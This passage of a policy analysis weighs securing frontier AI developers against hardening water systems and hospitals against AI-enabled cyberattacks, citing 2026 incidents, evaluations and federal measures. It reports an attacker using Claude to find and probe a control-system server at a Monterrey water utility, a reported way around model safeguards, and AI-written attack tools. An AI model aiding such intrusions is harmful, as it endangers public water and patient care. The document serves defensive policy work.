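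Two months later, attackers guessed the password to a control screen in Muleshoe, Texas, and a storage tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes. Hammer notes that investigators have linked the group responsible to Sandworm, the Russian military unit accused of causing the Ukrainian blackouts. Even with that connection, the group had apparently not found a way to hurt anyone with the water it controlled.

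The attacks of July 2026 were much more widespread. *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reproduces a CSIS count of attacked systems: 36 in Minnesota, nine in Michigan, three in Georgia, two in New Jersey and one in Alabama. The total of 51 is about half of the more than 100 systems that CISA says attackers targeted. CISA's figure includes every exposed system where it saw malicious activity, whether or not the water supply was affected.

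The largest known effect was in Clayton County, Georgia, where water pressure dropped and officials told roughly 300,000 customers to boil their water, according to Cyware, a security company. Minnesota, which had most of the attacks on the CSIS list, reported no effect on water quality. Similar attacks have continued. In September, Colorado's governor said foreign actors had changed equipment settings and disabled alarms at private water providers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California city faces water contamination scare after alarm indicates a tank trespasser* (2026).

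Poisoning a city's water is hard. Greg Pierce, a water researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, said the water in the system would heavily dilute any added substance. An intruder who has only taken over a controller can't add a new poison and has to misuse the treatment chemicals already at the plant. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* lists one such attempt, in April 2020, when Iran tried to raise chlorine levels in Israeli water.

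A more credible worst case is that treatment stops without anyone noticing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe intruders who falsify sensor readings and halt filtration so that contaminants reach customers. The harm could be on the scale of a 1993 accident in Milwaukee, when a parasite got through a filtration plant, made about 400,000 people ill and killed dozens. To cause similar harm, an attacker would have to stop the filters while the incoming water was contaminated, falsify the operators' displays, and hope that nobody tested a sample in a laboratory.

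Intruders could also break equipment. In *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026), a Vermont water operator said he considered remote poisoning difficult but had learned that hackers might burst a pipe by making the pressure fluctuate. A large city without water for a week would have trouble running its hospitals and fighting fires. But each water system serves its own area, so an attacker would have to succeed in many cities to do damage comparable to the blackout GovAI describes.

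### Hospitals

Attacks on health care have done the most documented harm to people. In February 2024, criminals used a stolen password to get into Change Healthcare, which handles payments and prescriptions for much of the American health system. Its owner, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom and put the attack's total cost for the year at about $3 billion. The American Hospital Association surveyed almost 1,000 hospitals, and 74% reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in getting treatment authorised.

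In June 2024, ransomware disabled Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. Without its computers, staff could not match blood for transfusions as quickly as usual, so hospitals relied on type O, which is safe for most patients, and the health service appealed for donors. Two hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. A year later, one of the trusts confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack, and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of the contributing factors.

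A single case like this can't show how many patients would have lived without the attack. *Hacked to Death?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) estimates this by comparing American hospitals before and during ransomware attacks with hospitals that were not attacked. It covers patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. About three in 100 Medicare patients in hospital normally die there, but the figure rose to about four in 100 among those already in hospital when an attack began. The paper estimates that attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

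The true toll was probably higher, because this estimate leaves out patients with other insurance and people whose ambulance had to travel further. Focusing on patients who were already in hospital makes the comparison more reliable, since the attack could not have changed which patients arrived. But sicker patients may have stayed while healthier ones went home, which would make the attacked hospitals look worse than they were.

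In a rough worst case with invented numbers, an attack that disabled 500 hospitals at once, each with 100 Medicare patients, would cause 500 deaths if one extra patient died for every 100. The death rate might also be higher than in past attacks, because neighbouring hospitals would be disrupted too and could take fewer patients.

Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the worst reasonable scenario is a more powerful WannaCry or NotPetya that uses AI and spreads out of its makers' control, according to Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, a Romanian report based on a Financial Times article. In his scenario, ambulances turn back and shops can't take payments. WannaCry is a partial precedent, having disrupted about a third of England's hospital and ambulance trusts in 2017. The attack on Change Healthcare also showed that attackers can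 disrupt hundreds of hospitals by breaching one supplier they all depend on.

### What has prevented a catastrophe

Manual operation has most often limited the damage. In Braham, Minnesota, staff isolated the attacked system, restored a backup and restarted the water plant in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. The town's water tower usually holds two days' supply, so no one lost water. In Plymouth, Minnesota, the attackers got into controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, and staff ran these sites by hand until they had dealt with the breach.

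Human operators can limit the harm from a cyberattack because an attacker can't hack a person turning a valve. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes them as a "non-digital barrier" that also helps systems recover after an attack. It warns that putting AI in charge of more equipment could weaken both protections. Manual work helps hospitals less because they depend heavily on information.

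Differences between sites also limit the harm, though less than one might think. The July attackers mainly targeted one manufacturer's controllers, and the security specialist Joshua Corman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that because victims use the same equipment, the vulnerabilities should in theory exist in all 50 states. But the same controller does different work at each site. The FBI found that the effect of the July attacks depended partly on whether the device controlled equipment or only monitored it. An attacker can change passwords the same way at every site, but to burst a pipe they have to learn how that site's pipe, pump and valve behave.

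Attackers have also held back. Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years when CISA and the FBI reported on them in 2024, but they are not known to have disrupted anything. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, said in Axios' *What a catastrophic AI cyberattack will look like* (2026) that states understand the risks of attacking the United States directly. Even Iran's suspected attacks on water systems in July, during a war, mostly locked operators out of their equipment. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, told McLaughlin they were a warning shot.

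But some attackers tried to do much worse and failed. In 2017, hackers linked to Russia broke into the safety systems of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Adevărul reports that a major accident might have followed if the hackers' software had not unexpectedly shut the plant down. The attackers in Poland tried to cut off people's heating in midwinter. Criminals who attack hospitals know that patients may suffer, and some use this to pressure hospitals into paying.

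States that hold back from deliberate attacks can still cause harm by accident. Several of the former officials Axios interviewed thought accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate major attack. NotPetya caused damage in many countries beyond Ukraine, and if a state let AI agents run an operation, they might be harder to predict than NotPetya was.

### What AI has changed so far

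AI has made it quicker to work out how to attack industrial equipment. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, an advisory published by NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA on 19 August 2026, reports that attackers were searching the internet for exposed Siemens controllers and using AI to write programs that could read and change the controllers' memory and instructions. Some of the targeted models control safety functions. The agencies say AI dramatically reduces the time and expertise needed to write such programs.

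The agencies believe the attackers are mainly exploring, testing their tools and preparing to cause disruption later. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* stresses that no destructive attacks have been confirmed. The programs rely on public information and known weaknesses, and the advisory doesn't attribute them to any particular model. The advisory is therefore weak evidence that attackers need a frontier model for this kind of work, although a better model might help them get further once they have broken in.

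The intrusion at the Mexican water utility mentioned earlier shows how AI can turn an ordinary break-in into an attack on physical equipment. Expert Insights' *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026) reports that the utility serves about five million people in and around Monterrey. In January 2026, an unknown attacker who had already stolen data from several government bodies broke into its office network. The attacker had no previous interest in industrial systems and asked Claude to explore the network.

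According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude then found a server that connected the office network to systems for monitoring and controlling equipment. It identified the server as important without being told to look for such things, read the manufacturer's documentation, and listed likely passwords. It tried them automatically, but none worked. Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the controls.

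Dragos examined more than 350 files from the campaign, mostly malicious programs written by AI. The largest had 17,000 lines and 49 modules, and Claude improved it as the attack went on. All of it used publicly known techniques, but tools that would once have taken days or weeks to build were ready in hours.

People who would secure infrastructure first can point out that the attacker in Monterrey used models available to paying customers, and that a decent password kept them out. Those who would secure AI developers and chips first can reply that an attacker with a model better at finding unknown flaws might have got in without the password. Nobody knows how many similar servers have unknown flaws that a frontier model could find. Even after getting into the server, the attacker would have had to learn how to do harm with the equipment.

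Dragos concludes that fears of AI independently disrupting infrastructure go beyond anything it has seen attackers do. Its chief executive, Robert Lee, thinks the danger is less severe than some people like to imagine but worse than most people realise, according to Adevărul. He expects attacks on operational technology to kill people, partly because AI could help Russian groups analyse the knowledge they have gathered over years of attacks on Ukraine's grid and use it on a larger scale. He told McLaughlin that he could not recall attacks ever affecting the operations of as many targets at once as they did in July.

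Lee has a commercial interest in alarm, but Dragos also plays down the most frightening claims about AI. His point about Russian knowledge implies, though he may not have intended it, that a spy agency would want a model it could run privately to keep such knowledge secret. An open-weight model would be enough, and a stolen frontier model might work better.

The growth of cybercrime also began before AI became useful to attackers. The security company Orange Cyberdefense tracked about 1,500 cases of online extortion in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025. It found about 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026, and at that rate the full year would reach about 10,000. None of the cases it analysed was a fully automated attack run by AI. Hospitals are among the targets of extortion, so they face a growing problem even if AI adds little to it.

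### Tests on simulated networks

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested how far AI models can get through simulated cyberattacks on their own. Its two main simulations are the 32-step attack on a company network described earlier and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In a study of models released up to February 2026, the best model averaged 9.8 steps on the company network with a fixed amount of computing power, compared with 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024. On the industrial system, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no attempt got past the third step.

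The difference fits the idea that attacking physical processes requires knowledge that office intrusions don't. But the percentages aren't directly comparable, because the two simulations have different numbers of steps and the steps vary in difficulty. Also, an attacker who gets a third of the way through a company network may already have stolen useful data, whereas one who gets a third of the way through an industrial attack has done no physical damage.

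The industrial results are almost certainly out of date. By July, two models completed the whole company-network attack in most attempts, though they may have had more computing power. Industrial skills probably improved over the same months too. The Frenos tests also suggest that the best models can now plan industrial attacks well.

The company network may matter more for hospitals. Criminals can lock a hospital's records without any knowledge of physical processes, and the skills they use are close to those tested on the company network. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, told Axios that it would take only a small step for someone to have an AI model pick out vulnerable hospitals and take them offline. He said this in February, just after hackers had forced the University of Mississippi's hospital system to close all its clinics.

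### How far catastrophe depends on frontier models

The harm recorded so far did not depend on frontier models. The criminals who disrupted London's blood tests, for example, did so before models were much good at hacking. Better models could make such attacks more common, but guarding model weights would not have prevented any of the incidents in this section.

A $100 billion blackout is different because the main constraint is organisation, which AI agents might supply. If an attack on 100 targets needed ten specialists per target, it would take 1,000 people, about the number RAND assigns to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. If agents did 90% of the work, it would take 100 people, the size of a routine operation by a leading state. A country that could not assemble 1,000 specialists might be able to assemble 100.

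The harm also depends on how reliably the model succeeds. At the success rates reported earlier, an attacker who tried once on each of 100 networks like the institute's simulated one would get through about ten with Kimi K3 and 60 to 70 with the best closed models. An attack that has to hit many places at once leaves no time for retries, so a frontier model helps it more than it helps a series of separate break-ins.

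An attack that relies on frontier capability does not necessarily rely on theft. A stolen model would give its thief an advantage for perhaps four to seven months, until free models caught up. An attack on dozens of utilities would take time to prepare. Volt Typhoon's hackers spent years inside American networks without using their access. AI would shorten the work, but an attacker who still needed a year could start with a stolen model and finish with a free one that was just as good. In that case, preventing the theft would delay the attack by a few months at most.

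Stealing a frontier model would make the greatest difference for a country in Iran's position. Iran is already attacking American infrastructure, it has less reason for restraint during a war, and the attacks blamed on it have used simple methods. The leading states may not need the model to cause a major blackout, and most criminals would struggle to steal it. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) expects criminal groups and less capable states to get autonomous hacking agents as costs fall, which would happen even if every developer kept its weights safe.

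The record also suggests that the worked comparison's assumption of $10 billion a month in extra damage is much too high for these three sectors. A lower figure doesn't change how the two options rank, but it can change whether each is worth its cost. At $1 billion a month, securing developers would save $1.8 billion and hardening infrastructure would save $3.6 billion. Under the invented costs used earlier, $1 billion for developers and $30 billion for infrastructure, only securing developers would save more than it costs. Spending the full $30 billion would then have to be justified by the lives it saved and the chance of a rare disaster, though the cheapest repairs could still save more than they cost.

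## How fast and at what cost each side can be hardened

Securing frontier developers requires difficult work at a few sites. Most of the work on water systems is simple, but it has to be done at tens of thousands of sites. A developer can usually pay for the work but may lose research time, while a small utility may have nobody to do it.

### A few rich companies

SL5 needs new buildings and redesigned chips, which is why the draft standard aims for 2028 or 2029. Some of that equipment doesn't exist yet, so any cost estimate is a guess. If the protection added 5% to the cost of a $50 billion data centre, the developer would pay another $2.5 billion, a large sum but a small share of what it already spends there.

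The lost research time may matter more. If isolation and compartmentalisation slowed research by 10%, a developer would lose about 1.2 months of progress each year. Its lead over rivals may be only a few months, so a company that hardens alone could lose it. If every American developer had to meet the same standard, none would fall behind the others, but foreign rivals would gain on all of them.

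Developers can't buy some of the security they need. ARI argues that they have commercial reasons to keep out criminals and competitors, but lack the resources to hold off a hostile state. Citing RAND, it adds that research into data centres that can resist state attacks is still underdeveloped.

### Fifty thousand water systems

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and most are small and have no IT department, according to Hammer. In May 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency reported that over 70% of the systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating basic cybersecurity requirements. Some had never changed default passwords. Others had one login for the whole staff, or had left former employees' accounts open.

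The inspected systems may not be typical, but if the same share applied nationally, about 35,000 systems would fall short. Suppose a technician needed two days at each one and cost $1,500 a day, including travel. The work would cost $105 million and keep about 320 technicians busy for a year. Those prices are invented, but five times that total would still be little more than the $500 million proposed for a different task. *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, by Kertai and Castro, calls for Congress to spend that amount on a one-time matching credit for using frontier models to find and fix flaws in critical or widely used systems.

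Attackers got in with a factory password at Aliquippa and a guessed one at Muleshoe, and the cheap fixes would close both routes. Separate logins also let a utility cut off one person without locking out everyone else, and show whose account an intruder used. But these fixes won't stop someone who exploits an unknown flaw, and the utility has to repeat them whenever a contractor installs another exposed modem.

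Deeper repairs cost more. CSIS expects upgrades against AI-enabled attacks to be expensive and partly custom-made, because many utilities run old control systems. At a hypothetical average of $50,000 each, upgrading 50,000 systems would cost $2.5 billion, the same as the hypothetical extra cost of securing one data centre.

| | Frontier developers | Community water systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | A handful of companies, each with several data centres | About 50,000 |
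| Owners' means | Large budgets and their own security teams | Small budgets, often no IT staff |
| Quick work | Fewer copies of the weights and fewer people with access | New passwords, separate logins, controllers off the open internet |
| Slow work | Isolated buildings, new chips, staff vetting | Replacing old control systems, adding physical limits |
| Hardest cost to bear | Slower research | Skilled people on site |

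### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Changing a password takes minutes, but repairing a software flaw can take months. Project Glasswing has sped up finding flaws far more than fixing them.

By 22 May 2026 Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202, and confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as high or critical. Aspen Digital counts all 1,587 as serious, which overstates the number confirmed as high or critical by about 45%.

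Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 high or critical flaws, some of them unchecked, and knew of patches for 75. It gave three reasons for the low number. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that period had only just begun. Anthropic may have missed patches released without an announcement. But many maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked it to slow down.

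Later figures help test the first of these explanations. They cover flaws of every severity, so they can't be compared with the 530 and 75. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the May totals on the same basis, and Anthropic (2026) published new totals in November.

| Flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
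| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports with a patch doubled, but the backlog of reports without one tripled. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those reports still had no known patch more than five months later. The 90-day period therefore can't explain most of the backlog, although some reports were mistakes or duplicates and needed no patch.

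Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public records. Anthropic's total includes fixes that maintainers released without a public notice, which may explain part of the difference. Garrity also complains that the work of checking reports is shifting to maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains Curl, received 45 reports, and 19 of the 34 he analysed weren't security flaws. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed across all projects, but 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without that review.

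AI can already write many patches cheaply. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, AI systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. Each task took an average of 45 minutes and cost about $152, according to Hammer. Companies can use this speed on code they own. Anthropic says a tool for scanning company code helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. But an open-source maintainer has to understand a stranger's report and then make sure the fix won't break software that thousands of others depend on.

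Skipping some of the testing gets patches to users faster. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish testing them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). A hospital that installs these patches early has to find out for itself whether they break anything.

The patching backlog also limits what defenders gain from keeping a powerful model out of attackers' hands. Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day. Six more months at that rate would leave thousands of known flaws unpatched, so paying people to check reports and release fixes would help defenders make better use of their head start.

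### Organisations that patch late

Users also have far more patches to install than before. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in November 2026, up from an average of around 100 a month the year before, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, examine what they call trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. Such organisations are common. In a British government survey the paper cites, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

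Neglecting security can be a reasonable risk while attackers are scarce. Suppose a criminal has a 5% chance of getting a $20,000 ransom from a small clinic, so an attack brings in $1,000 on average. If the attack takes $3,000 worth of a skilled person's time, the criminal will choose another target. If AI cuts that cost to $100, the attack becomes profitable even though nothing at the clinic has changed.

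Murphy and Stone expect AI to bring in less skilled attackers too. They also think AI will remove clues that investigators use to identify attackers, such as reused code and the hours they work, so the fear of arrest will deter fewer people. The argument about profit applies mainly to criminals. A state that wants to frighten the public may attack a town's water system even if the attack makes no money.

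Some organisations know the danger and still patch late. In March 2017 the American credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw and started patching at once. It relied on employees to remember which machines ran the affected software, and they missed an old web application. Attackers got in through it in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice. Auditors had told the company years earlier to automate its patching and list all its equipment. Murphy and Stone acknowledge that one case can't prove a trend, but Equifax had a security executive and regular audits, which most small utilities lack.

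Small operators may also have to wait for manufacturers to update their equipment. After Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, was discovered in 2014, website owners could update quickly, but users of some industrial control systems had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to rebuild and test its product. If the manufacturer had gone out of business, they never got an update. Disconnecting such equipment from the internet may be the only affordable protection.

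Later events support part of the forecast Murphy and Stone made in 2025. According to Help Net Security, Google reported in November 2026 that at least one group of attackers no longer needed a human to turn a new patch into a working attack. Meanwhile, the median time defenders take to fix a flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities has risen from 32 days to 43, Aspen Digital reports.

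That list at least makes the workload manageable. Hackaday reports that by November, only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 were on it. A hospital with one technician can start with those, although a flaw is added only after attackers have used it.

Murphy and Stone warn against waiting for an attack before spending on security, because a wave of attacks would leave everyone competing for the same few specialists. They suggest putting one senior person in charge of security, listing all equipment and measuring how long patches take to install. For governments, they propose letting people sue companies that lose their data through poor security, and subsidising audits for small organisations. The audits suit a town's water utility better than the lawsuits, since its customers would pay the damages through their bills.

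### Where the two sides compete

Since developers pay for most of their own security, they compete with utilities more for people than for money. A developer can pay security engineers far more than a utility can, and when it hires hundreds of them, it makes hiring harder for everyone else. The effect on water systems is probably small, because few of those engineers would have gone to work for a small town. It may be larger for hospital groups, power companies and the contractors who serve many utilities.

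The two sides compete most clearly for experts' time inside the government. CSIS notes that President Trump's June order on AI security gave CISA and the National Security Agency a role in designing classified tests of what frontier models can do in cyberattacks. Both agencies also have to help coordinate repairs to ordinary software, so an expert who spends a month on one task isn't available for the other.

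Threat intelligence is easier to share than staff. Once analysts have described how a foreign group breaks into networks, the government can send the same warning to five developers and 50,000 utilities at little extra cost. But it still has to decide which groups to watch, and a spy service that wants model weights may not be the one attacking water utilities. Each utility also needs someone to read the warning and act on it.

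The two sides also compete for officials' attention. In April 2026, Kertai and Castro complained that the government had focused on securing AI systems and had done relatively little about attackers using AI against everything else. The government has since done more about such attacks.

### What Washington did in 2026

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, put federal systems ahead of AI developers and utilities. The White House's summary of the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists national security, military and civilian federal systems as the priorities. The order told CISA's director to "expedite and prioritize" the defence of the civilian federal systems. The government therefore competes with AI developers and utilities for the same experts.

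The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those who should benefit from more federal security tools, including access to advanced models. The order's pre-release review of new frontier models is voluntary.

Ten days later the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing concerns about a reported way around their safeguards. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Anthropic then published tests of the same technique on less capable commercial models, which Aspen Digital reads as an indirect challenge to the restrictions. The restrictions limited who could use the two models but did not make their weights harder to steal.

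The order also told the Treasury to work with other agencies, and "in voluntary collaboration" with AI companies, to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, as quoted by Mayer Brown (2026). The government launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July. It works within VINCE, a platform CISA already used to coordinate reports of flaws, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. The White House (2026) said the project would use "existing authorities and resources". If that means no new staff, running it will take people away from other work.

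Gold Eagle could stop agencies and companies from duplicating each other's work and direct maintainers to the most urgent flaws. Glasswing's figures suggest that Gold Eagle's success will depend on how many people it has checking and repairing flaws.

CISA's new patching directive, BOD 26-04, applies to civilian federal agencies. It ranks flaws by four things:

- whether the affected system is exposed;
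- whether attackers already use the flaw;
- whether they can automate the attack;
- how much control a successful attack would give them.

In November CISA gave agencies three days to fix an actively exploited flaw in a remote-login program. A small utility couldn't meet that deadline for every serious flaw, but it could use CISA's ranking to decide what to fix first.

CISA's CI Fortify programme comes closest to what advocates of securing infrastructure first want. It asks operators to plan for computer failures and prepare to run their services offline. A Department of Homeland Security official described this as spending on "harm reduction, not just risk reduction" (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

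The idea came from Australia. Canada has a related initiative called Minimum Vital Canada, in which the government meets infrastructure operators to work out the smallest number of systems they need to keep running. This could make hardening much cheaper. Suppose a utility has 200 connected devices but can supply safe water with 15 of them. It can protect and practise with those 15 first, and accept that the billing system may be down for a week. The Canadian approach starts with the services people can't do without, unlike the American order, which began by ranking the government's own networks.

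Rankings and exercises still don't provide the staff to run those 15 devices by hand.

### Making AI a critical infrastructure sector

The United States designates 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, water and health care. ARI wants the president to add an AI sector covering model development, data centres, chip manufacturing and the services that deliver models to customers.

The new sector would get a lead federal agency to coordinate protection and develop security standards. Companies would have to report serious incidents under an existing law, and the government would identify the firms whose failure would do the most damage. Intelligence agencies would assess threats to the sector and share what they legally could. ARI also asks Congress to fund research into data centre security and to have CISA set up a task force to audit the sites.

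To qualify as a new sector under CISA's test, a sector must be coherent, its disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must leave a gap, and government coordination must help. In 2024 the Biden administration declined to add space systems or the bioeconomy as sectors. Officials said space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made little sense, and that the risks to the bioeconomy weren't distinctive enough. ARI replies that AI has no comparable regulator and faces unusual threats, such as the theft of model weights.

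That answers the bioeconomy objection better than the space objection. ARI itself describes AI as embedded in government, finance, energy and software, so officials could again say that existing agencies should handle it. A sector limited to frontier developers and the data centres that hold their model weights would be easier to justify.

Water has been designated a critical sector for years, but most of the systems the Environmental Protection Agency inspected still failed basic requirements. Designation brings coordination and information, which small utilities can't use without money and staff. AI developers have both but lack the government's knowledge of foreign spies, so designation might help them more than it has helped water utilities. But if CISA had to audit data centres without extra staff, it would have less time for the utilities.

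### What can start at once

Developers can take several steps now without waiting for SL5:

- Delete spare copies of the weights, and remove access from staff and contractors who don't need it.
- Limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, starting with models that have no customers.
- Separate ordinary business software from research systems, since intruders got into such software in 2026.
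- Put security requirements into the next chip orders and building plans.

The last step commits a developer to little construction, but keeps it from buying equipment that it can't secure later.

Utilities and hospitals can also start with small jobs:

- Replace default passwords, give each person a separate login and close former employees' accounts.
- Take controllers off the open internet.
- List all connected equipment, and mark what must keep working in an emergency.
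- Keep offline copies of controller programs and essential patient records, and practise working without computers.
- Patch the flaws on CISA's exploited list before the rest.

The government can send the same threat warnings to both sides and pay people to check flaws that AI has found. Neither requires it to decide whether developers or utilities come first. But it must choose between them when it assigns scarce specialists to SL5 projects, data centre audits or the redesign of old control systems.

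Even the simple jobs may be too much for a utility with three employees, so someone will have to visit to help. At the invented prices used earlier, visiting all 35,000 systems would cost less than a twentieth as much as securing one data centre.
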